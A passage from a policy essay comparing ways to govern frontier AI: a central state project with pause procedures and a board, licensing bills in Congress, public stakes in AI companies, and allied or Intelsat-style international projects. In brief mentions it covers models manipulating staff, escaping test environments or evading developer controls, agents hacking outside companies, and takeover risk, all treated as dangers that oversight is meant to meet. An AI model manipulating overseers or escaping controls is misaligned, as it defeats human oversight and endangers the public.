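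Proposals for a state-led project differ on commercial products. Aschenbrenner would largely leave civilian uses until the international situation had settled, and cites the precedent of Boeing, which built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. Harris and Harris would have the project sell any model it could sell securely and return the profits to the original investors, perhaps in proportion to each lab's market value when the labs merged. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a narrower project that does only the initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Under any of these plans, chips that serve customers can't also train the next model, so the head of the project would have to ration them.

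### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, but proposes seven measures to make one less dangerous: reporting rules, pause procedures, a board, auditors and risk monitors, an intelligence and crisis-planning office, a programme to develop ways of verifying treaties, and a plan for AI systems that do AI research.

The pause procedures are the most concrete. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model during the assignment, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it to internal reviewers within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse admits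 that a saboteur might abuse the system, and relies on the rapid review to limit the damage.

The board would also vote before the initial training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing members much as the United States chooses its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five experts, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, so Congress would have to give the new one binding power.

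Some of the other safeguards guard against self-deception. The team that estimates the risk would be separate from the people who manage it, and the office that tracks China's progress would be separate from the builders, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The project would also cap how much AI researchers could speed up its work, since a thirtyfold acceleration could require thirty times as many hours of human review.

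Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that kept to these rules would therefore probably spend a good deal of time paused, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it should accept that. The Commission's programme probably could not do the same, because its stated purpose is racing.

### What it would cost

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, which takes the figure from Aschenbrenner, puts the modern equivalent at about $100 billion. That implies a GDP of $25 trillion, and the US economy is now larger. With a rough figure of $31 trillion for 2026, the same share comes to more:

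0.4% × $31 trillion = $124 billion

Jacobin cites a Bloomberg estimate that investors planned to put some $700 billion into AI in 2026:

$700 billion ÷ $31 trillion = 2.3% of GDP

$700 billion ÷ $124 billion = 5.6

Private investment in AI in 2026 is between five and six times what either programme would cost at its peak today, or seven times using the $100 billion figure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the $700 billion covers a whole industry, including data centres that mostly serve customers and presumably some spending outside the United States. A single project could be done for much less. But even Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, spread over three years, would cost about $333 billion a year, or 1.1 percent of GDP, nearly three times Apollo's peak share.

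The federal government's research and development portfolio is about $200 billion, according to Schneier and Sanders. Harris and Harris noted that the $300 billion the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 equaled almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They conclude that private investors would have to keep paying for the models, in return for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security, control research and oversight.

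Buying the companies would cost extra. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* valued half the equity of the top seven companies at about $2.5 trillion, so all of it would cost about $5 trillion, or 16 percent of GDP. A government could pay less by buying only the AI laboratories, without businesses such as Google's advertising. Contracts would be cheaper still, which helps explain why the national security plans rely on them.

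### Speed, staff and competition

Supporters expect a merger to speed up American work, because one team with every company's chips can attempt a larger training run than any company could alone. But progress also depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which data to collect and how to fix a failing run. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, while a merged project depends on a single management. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to bring more bureaucracy and less innovation, and are unsure whether the extra computing power would make up for this.

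The Manhattan Project is mixed evidence for a state-led AI project, because the government started slowly and then moved very fast. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the government at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. The United States had a bomb by 1945. Unlike an AI project, though, the Manhattan Project didn't have to take over a working industry.

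Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run an AI project well from day to day. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that it could either, but thinks the alternative is worse. The usual reply is that companies can do the technical work while officials supervise it and handle security. This is sensible, but every decision the state leaves to the contractors brings the project closer to a hybrid and weakens the claim that a single accountable chain of command runs it.

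Staff might leave a state-led project. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers go elsewhere. Losing them is easier to accept if the project aims to provide a public service than if it aims to stay ahead of China. A contractor could keep paying market salaries, but money wouldn't compensate everyone for remote sites and constant monitoring. A ban on private frontier training would remove alternative jobs only within the country. Aschenbrenner counts on a sense of duty, which brought scientists to Los Alamos in wartime, but many AI researchers may not see the present as a war.

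A merger would also end some useful competition. Rival companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that even half-ownership by the government would give China the lead. A project could imitate some of the competition between companies by funding separate teams for each approach to safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and by giving auditors real access. But a manager can close an internal team that reports bad news, which a manager can't do to a competitor.

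### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several and find it very unclear which is better. Their best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They don't expect it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much. They also don't expect it to make the US much more likely to beat China, because China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the project's model weights. They call the work a rough research note and warn against being very confident that a single project would be good.

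They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get involved through contracts and partnerships.

They could change their minds if it turned out that only a central project can be secure enough, or that regulation will fail to restrain competing companies. They could also do so if China lacked the chips to respond, which would give the United States a longer lead and more time for safety, or if somebody designed a project with reliable checks on its power, though they had seen no convincing plan for one. They put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend)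 below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of stopping in time. They are more confident that a well-designed arrangement of either kind would be much better than a bad one, and that the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects.

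## The case for private development under a state veto

Hadshar and Davidson lean towards having several AI projects rather than one. A state veto would preserve several projects while giving a public body the final say on what they release. The companies would keep their investors and staff and continue to compete, and the government would pay for testers rather than training runs.

The main argument is that a developer earns the revenue from an early release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. A security mandate protects such a model from theft but doesn't stop the developer from selling it. A veto also protects careful developers from careless ones in the same country, because all of them have to pass the same test and none can gain by skipping it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*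 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, as saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

The state can also reverse a release, but only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, so a veto on an open-weight model works only if the state uses it before release.

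### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to define which models need permission. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covered foundation (general-purpose) models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that total included the original training run and any later substantial modification. The bill's higher tiers depended on what a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI over the previous 36 months. Under these rules, a company could not leave out a large later stage of training or escape by splitting itself up, two of the evasions that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. The rules would still not cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

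The law must also specify whether a developer needs permission to use a model inside the company. Developers use unreleased models for their own coding and research. A model could therefore escape a test environment, or help build its successor, months before the developer applies to sell it.

Next, the developer submits its evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, lists the risks a company should test for, including cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The company would also add safeguards and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI opposes a veto and doesn't present this as a licence application, but a licensing body would need much the same evidence.

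Testers need access to the model too. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would have run a programme examining training data and weights, and developers would have had to keep a system off the market until it met the criteria. It is safer for testers to work on the developer's machines, because a government copy of the weights would create a second place to steal them from. Ideally, they would test the model with and without its safeguards, because a thief could remove them.

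The testers could be officials or private firms. Officials can use classified knowledge, for example about weapons design, that most private testers lack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, points out that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing.

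OpenAI wants the statute to set a deadline for the agency, after which the developer may release the model without penalty. Under a true licence, the developer cannot release the model until the agency approves it, even if the agency is late. OpenAI's rule gives developers a reason to hope that the agency stays understaffed, while a true licence gives officials little reason to hurry, since the public will blame them more readily for a disaster than for a delay. One compromise is a fixed period that the agency can extend once, in writing, if its tests have already found a specific danger.

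The standard for refusal probably matters most. Anthropic has proposed a narrow one in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

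The word "imminent" could exclude a lot. Suppose testers think there is a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone cause $200 billion of damage within a year:

2% × $200 billion = $4 billion

The expected damage is four times Anthropic's threshold, yet a judge might not call a 2 percent chance of harm imminent. Medicine regulation takes the opposite approach and requires the maker to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. That rule could stop every release if applied literally to frontier AI, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for the most advanced models. A workable standard would have to lie between the two, and the regulator would sometimes approve models that it could not show to be safe.

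Finally, a developer needs a way to appeal. US courts can already overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence, but an ordinary lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier. A licensing law would therefore need a fast procedure, with judges or experts cleared to see classified test results. It would also have to keep the model off the market during the appeal, at least where the alleged danger is severe, because otherwise developers could get around any refusal by appealing.

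### Three bills in Congress

Washington's interest in licensing AI models faded after 2023 and returned in 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned to fighting state attempts at regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the latest change in attitude to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. In July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Senate negotiators also wanted to let the government block models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

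The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as a separate bill seven weeks after the draft appeared, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. Bullock thought the larger draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption of state AI laws.

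*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion in early December, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service).

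| Bill | Regulator and testers | Power to block | Safety and security duties | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department, including CAISI; government evaluators work inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halt orders | Government safety standards, published frameworks, incident reports; CAISI can limit the growth of capabilities | Sets a floor; states may go further |
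| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department; independent organizations test | No release without approval | Evaluation and approval before release | Stronger state laws remain |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department; independent organizations test | Government can block dangerous models | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws remain |

MONITOR is the only full licensing regime of the three, but Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models before developers use them internally and again before release. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and the sponsors' outline adds civil penalties for breaking the rules.

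SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to effectively ban fully automated AI research. The provision would face the measurement problems that Kaplan raised about OpenAI's proposed limit, though a regulator could at least make every developer take the same test.

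The comparison does not mention any duty to protect model weights. Without one, a bill would make the veto easy to evade, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the state's permission. California's SB 53 would still apply, but it sets no minimum standard for protecting weights.

Timing is a problem for all three bills. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it in January, companies wouldn't face the main requirements until July 2028. The government could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but for those 18 months it would have few of the routine tests that might reveal an emergency.

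### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo CAISI evaluation before public release, once the agency had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings along with its response. The blueprint would also require cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased weights, and annual independent audits. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

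The blueprint says that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one company. That is hard to reconcile with letting each company make the final decision about its own releases. OpenAI's answer appears to be that CAISI would supply the facts and elected politicians would then decide whether more rules were needed. But Congress might take a year to pass a law, and developers would keep releasing models in the meantime.

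Publishing the test results would still put some pressure on a developer. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would face hostile press coverage, and anyone harmed could use the report in court. The legal risk would depend on the liability rules, and the Institute for Security and Technology complains that OpenAI states liability as a single principle without turning it into a workable standard. OpenAI's November proposal for agreed limits is closer to a licence, but it doesn't name a body that could refuse one.

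Anthropic's draft includes a veto. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine labs and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would override some state laws. Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented policies the company had promoted since June.

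Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of the time and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. A law that lists the grounds for blocking a model implies that officials may not use others, and the government had already restricted Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, without any such list. Someone who mistrusts officials could see this limit as the draft's main attraction, because a short list of grounds makes it harder for a president to punish a company over politics. But it would also keep an honest regulator from blocking a model over an unfamiliar danger that isn't on the list.

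### The soft nationalization thesis

Both companies accept more inspection than federal law required in 2026, but they try to keep refusals rare. In their soft nationalization thesis, Cheng and Katzke predict that such limits won't last, because the government can get what it wants in nearly every scenario by combining its powers.

The thesis orders each kind of power from mild to severe. Oversight might start with reports on a developer's work, move to inspections, and end with government staff permanently inside the company, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Limits on development could follow Belfield's steps from notice of a training run to official approval, then extend to a general licence and, in an extreme case, a ban. Government influence over management might go from advisers to board seats to choosing executives, as happened in 2008 when the US government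 took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

SAFE's embedded evaluators and MONITOR's licence fit this pattern well. But the thesis is almost impossible to refute if every new rule counts as evidence for it. Nuclear operators and drug makers have worked under licences and inspections for decades, and nobody describes them as nationalized. The thesis is useful only if it predicts that the government will keep gaining powers until it can steer the developers' most important decisions.

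It would count against the thesis if models became more dangerous but Congress or the courts made lasting cuts to the government's powers and nothing replaced them. Enacting Anthropic's narrow grounds for refusal, with no other new powers, would be a small step in that direction. A sudden takeover while milder powers were still available would also count against the thesis, which treats full nationalization as a last resort. The thesis would also fail if the government gained many powers but companies still routinely overrode its wishes on security, because a takeover might then look necessary.

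The thesis's claim that the United States won't slow its own developers without an international agreement that includes China is already in some doubt. SAFE would let CAISI slow them, and the government would disprove the claim if it used that power without such an agreement. As of early December, Congress had passed none of the three bills, so the strongest support for the thesis came from the executive branch, including the order restricting Fable 5.

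### Capture, delay and thin expertise

A regulator is "captured" when it starts serving the industry it oversees. This is a real risk in frontier AI, because a handful of rich companies know more than the regulator, offer its staff their next jobs, and have already written proposals for the law. Letting companies hire and pay their own evaluators is also a weakness, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because an evaluator who fails too many models may not be hired again. The regulator could remove that incentive by assigning evaluators to companies and collecting the fees itself.

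Critics also suspect that large companies want licensing to keep out small ones. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 made this plausible. By 2026, however, OpenAI opposed giving CAISI a veto and Anthropic wanted a narrow one, positions they would be unlikely to take if they expected a strict licence to protect them. High spending thresholds would exempt most small developers. Leaving state laws in place gives some further protection, because a company that had captured the federal regulator would still be subject to California's laws.

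How much delay costs depends on what the licence covers. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and each review takes one month. If the licence covers only public release, customers get every model a month late, but the delays don't add up, because the company trains the next model during the review. If the company also has to wait before using the model internally, and needs each model to build the next, the cycle grows from three months to four:

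12 ÷ 3 = 4 models a year, and 12 ÷ 4 = 3 models a year

Under the stricter licence, this developer would lose a quarter of its progress. Supporters of a slowdown might welcome that, but anyone worried about China's progress would not. Testers inside the company could shorten the wait by starting before training ended. A regulator could also let software makers use a model early to fix software flaws, much as Anthropic did with Mythos, while it finished testing the model for general release.

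Officials' lack of expertise is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that, under OpenAI's plan, the requirement to be evaluated applies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to do the evaluations. OpenAI proposes fast hiring at competitive pay, temporary government postings for industry researchers, and access to classified computers. The postings would bring in people who understand the newest models, but some of them would be judging a company they hoped to return to, which makes regulatory capture more likely. Barring them from evaluating their former employers' models would help, but because there are about five frontier labs, it would also rule out some of the best-qualified testers.

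A veto needs far fewer specialists than a state-led project, because testing a model is a smaller job than building one. But even excellent testers will get ambiguous results, so the law has to specify whether a model can be released in those cases.

### The First Amendment

The US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. If a model's weights or answers count as speech, requiring a licence to release it looks a lot like prior restraint.

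The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a mathematician challenged rules that required an export licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel held that the source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The decision isn't binding because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did.

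The government could reply that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks. It could also rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In that case, another appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

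On that reasoning, the government's position would be strongest if it refused a licence because a model can break into hospital networks by itself. A refusal because the model explains dangerous biology would be easier to challenge, since the harm comes from information that a person reads and uses. A refusal over a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail. Openly released weights may also get more protection than a paid service, because posting a file for anyone to study looks more like publishing.

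The Supreme Court has also set procedural limits on censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films, it required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period and then either approve the film or go to court to justify a ban. Courts don't require all of this when a licensing rule applies regardless of what the speaker is saying, so a law aimed strictly at a model's abilities might not have to meet every requirement. If *Freedman* did apply, the government could briefly hold a model back for testing, but to block it for longer it would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous. A licensing law that treated official silence as a refusal would probably be unconstitutional.

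## The case for shared ownership and joint projects

A government can gain a say over a developer's releases without passing a licensing law, by becoming one of the developer's owners or running a joint project with it. Supporters also point out that if AI companies come to earn a large part of the world's income, a public that holds shares will get some of it. Bostrom's point that foreign shareholders have less reason to race applies here too. These arrangements range from one government's small stake in one company to a treaty under which many countries own a single project.

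### Trump's proposal for public stakes

On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the US government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He had been discussing the idea with executives for more than a year, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’ of Major AI*. Altman had suggested that companies give up shares voluntarily, and the government might then pay dividends to the public. The announcement still surprised some leading developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

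By early December there was no public sign of a deal for the government to take a stake in an AI lab. OpenAI had reportedly offered 5 percent in July, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. At a White House lunch with AI executives on 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). In an interview published two days later, he ruled out nationalizing the labs but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

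One obstacle to shared ownership is legal. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that it was unclear what mechanism the government could use when Trump first raised the idea. The government had acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting $8.9 billion of federal support, mostly grants it already owed the company, into shares. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable grants to convert, so they would have to donate the shares, or Congress would have to buy or tax them.

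### What a stake could do about an unsafe release

The Intel stake gives the government very little control. The government has no board seat and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommends. Trump values the stake as an investment and told TIME it had made the country about "$60 billion".

US Steel is close to the opposite case. In June 2025, the government received a "golden share" in the company as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. The share pays no dividends but gives the government a veto over specified decisions. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad or cut the investment it promised, among other things. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its veto.

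Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Monday, and on the Friday before, government testers conclude that it can break into hospital networks by itself. With a 10 percent non-voting stake, the government would get a tenth of any dividends and could sell its shares in protest. It could also sue the directors for neglecting their duties, but not in time to stop the release.

A 10 percent voting stake is only slightly more useful, because shareholders elect directors and don't usually vote on products. To replace the board, the government would need the support of shareholders with more than another 40 percent of the votes. Many technology companies also give their founders extra votes. If the founders own 20 of every 100 shares and each of theirs has ten votes, the government's 10 shares count for much less:

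10 ÷ (20 × 10 + 80) = 3.6% of the votes

With a golden share, the government could stop the release over the weekend, but only if the list of decisions that need its consent includes releasing a dangerous model. A list like US Steel's would not give it that power. The list would also have to cover the company's internal use of the model. Even then, a rival that hadn't issued a golden share could release a similar model.

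A golden share that covers releases is therefore a licence for one company, created by contract. Because the company agreed to it, it might avoid some of the First Amendment problems of licensing, although courts limit the government's power to make people trade constitutional rights for favours. Its main weakness is that a veto negotiated in private doesn't have to come with a public standard for refusal or a right of appeal. US Steel's charter gives one person a lot of discretion, because it assigns the veto to Trump by name while he is president.

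### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield argues for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies by ranking three kinds of project on each of seven properties that any project to build advanced AI should have. A rank of 1 is the best.

| Property | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
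| Secure | Thieves cannot take the system and misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | No deployment until rigorous tests show the system is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The project's owners are unlikely to use AI against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
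| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project comes first on five of the seven, but the rankings are Belfield's judgements. Adding them up would be a mistake, because if a project never happens, its other scores don't matter. Belfield presents the comparison as a contribution to the debate rather than a verdict.

The argument for the high ranks is that allies make a project harder to hide and harder to abuse. A president could secretly order a national project to attack a rival, but would struggle to persuade several governments and companies to take part. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run was starting and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of that information with China to reassure it. Allies would bring money, researchers, electricity and parts of the chip supply chain, which should lengthen the project's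 lead and leave more time for testing.

The partnership would begin with a pilot, a single cluster in the United States. The governments would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips for it, because companies would already have ordered the current one. If the first model went well, the governments would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, much as the European physics laboratory CERN built its accelerators one after another. Chipmakers would later sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Private developers could buy the older chips or join the partnership. Belfield compares the finished model to enriched uranium, which a central plant makes and licensed power stations use under inspection.

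Three other institutions would support the partnership. Each country would regulate its own developers, along the lines described earlier. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that these national systems worked and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. All four institutions use access to chips as the incentive, so they would work badly if good chips became easy to get elsewhere.

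Belfield expects the allies to have less power than the word "partnership" suggests. The US government would consult them but make the decisions itself, without formal votes, which might cause deadlock or let the allies outvote it. The allies could complain or leave. A threat to leave would be serious coming from the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but less so from East Asian allies that depend on the United States for defence. The high rank for legitimacy therefore rests on public debate in several countries and the allies' threat to leave.

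### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which other countries would have votes. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The paper is a short research note with a draft treaty, and its author is tentative about the idea and expects many of the details to be wrong.

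Intelsat, the international communications satellite organization, began with a small group of countries and an interim agreement. The United States, the only member able to launch the satellites, started with about 61 percent of the votes. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent. Intelsat shows that a dominant country may accept less control over time, but satellites didn't threaten to make its partners powerless, as AI might. The Soviet Union also stayed outside and set up its own network, and a similar split would be much more dangerous with AI.

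Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because the author hopes that China will join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

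The United States would own 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. All countries "in good standing", meaning those that didn't attack members or train large models without permission, would share 10 percent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, need two-thirds. If countries bought all the available shares, the United States would need another 14.7 percent of the votes, nearly everything the other founders have. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, those shares would carry no votes, and the American share would rise:

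52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, assuming that the shares reserved for countries in good standing carry votes. The note's main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, which prevents the United States from deciding alone. The draft treaty omits this condition, so its check on American power could depend on who bought the shares.

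Half of the 10 percent for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose the project distributed $100 billion in profit among 190 countries with 8 billion people. A country of 50 million would receive:

$5 billion ÷ 190 + $5 billion × (50 million ÷ 8 billion) ≈ $58 million

That is a little over $1 a person, while the American share would be about $150 a person. This comparison overstates the American advantage, because the United States would also pay most of the costs. Profits from AGI might also be a hundred times larger than these figures assume. Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. For a small country that believes it, that promise may be worth more than the money.

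The project is designed for the possibility that the United States might break its word. Half of the computing power would be in other founders' territory, and every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could use them.

### Can an owner regulate?

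A government that profits from a company may be reluctant to restrain it. Suppose a release would add 5 percent to the value of a company worth $852 billion. A government with a 10 percent stake would gain:

10% × 5% × $852 billion = $4.3 billion

Officials would lose that gain by blocking the release. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, listed regulatory conflicts among the questions the offer raised. A company could also give up shares to get gentler treatment. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) described the June proposal as a demand for a cut in exchange for not attacking the companies.

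Defenders of public stakes can reply that the US government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger interest in AI profits than a 5 percent stake would. This is a good answer to the general worry about the government's financial interest in AI. But every company pays tax, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour OpenAI over its competitors. Altman's idea of equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the reason to favour one leader over another, but officials would still have a reason to favour the leaders over a new company trying to catch up.

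The government could also separate ownership from regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety. An independent fund could hold non-voting AI shares while CAISI tested the models, and the two would not communicate about releases. A president who could dismiss the heads of both would weaken the separation. Ownership and regulation are harder to separate with a golden share, because using the share is a form of regulation.

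The conflict is worse in a joint project, where the owners also decide when to deploy. Needing six founders to agree restrains the United States, but all six would profit from going ahead. Belfield's partnership partly addresses this, since the International AI Agency could oversee it from outside.

### Would the United States trust its allies with the weights?

Each government that joins a project adds people who could leak its secrets. The usual example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Belfield points out that several of the other atomic spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the secrets safe. The United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and builds fighter aircraft with them.

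Belfield would keep the cluster in the United States, put American agencies in charge of security, and let allies use the model through software without receiving its weights. This is fairly reassuring about security, but it makes the allies dependent on American goodwill. An alternative would send the weights to licensed organizations in each country, but every copy would need protection from foreign spies.

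Forethought's split encryption is meant to satisfy both sides. It protects stored weights well, because a thief would have to steal from six founders. On ordinary hardware, though, the chips need decrypted weights while the model runs, and a government that seized a running data centre might get them. The plan therefore also needs the shutdown switches, which other founders would have to use in time. Forethought's note proposes the encryption only if it proves technically feasible.

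### Would agreement come too late?

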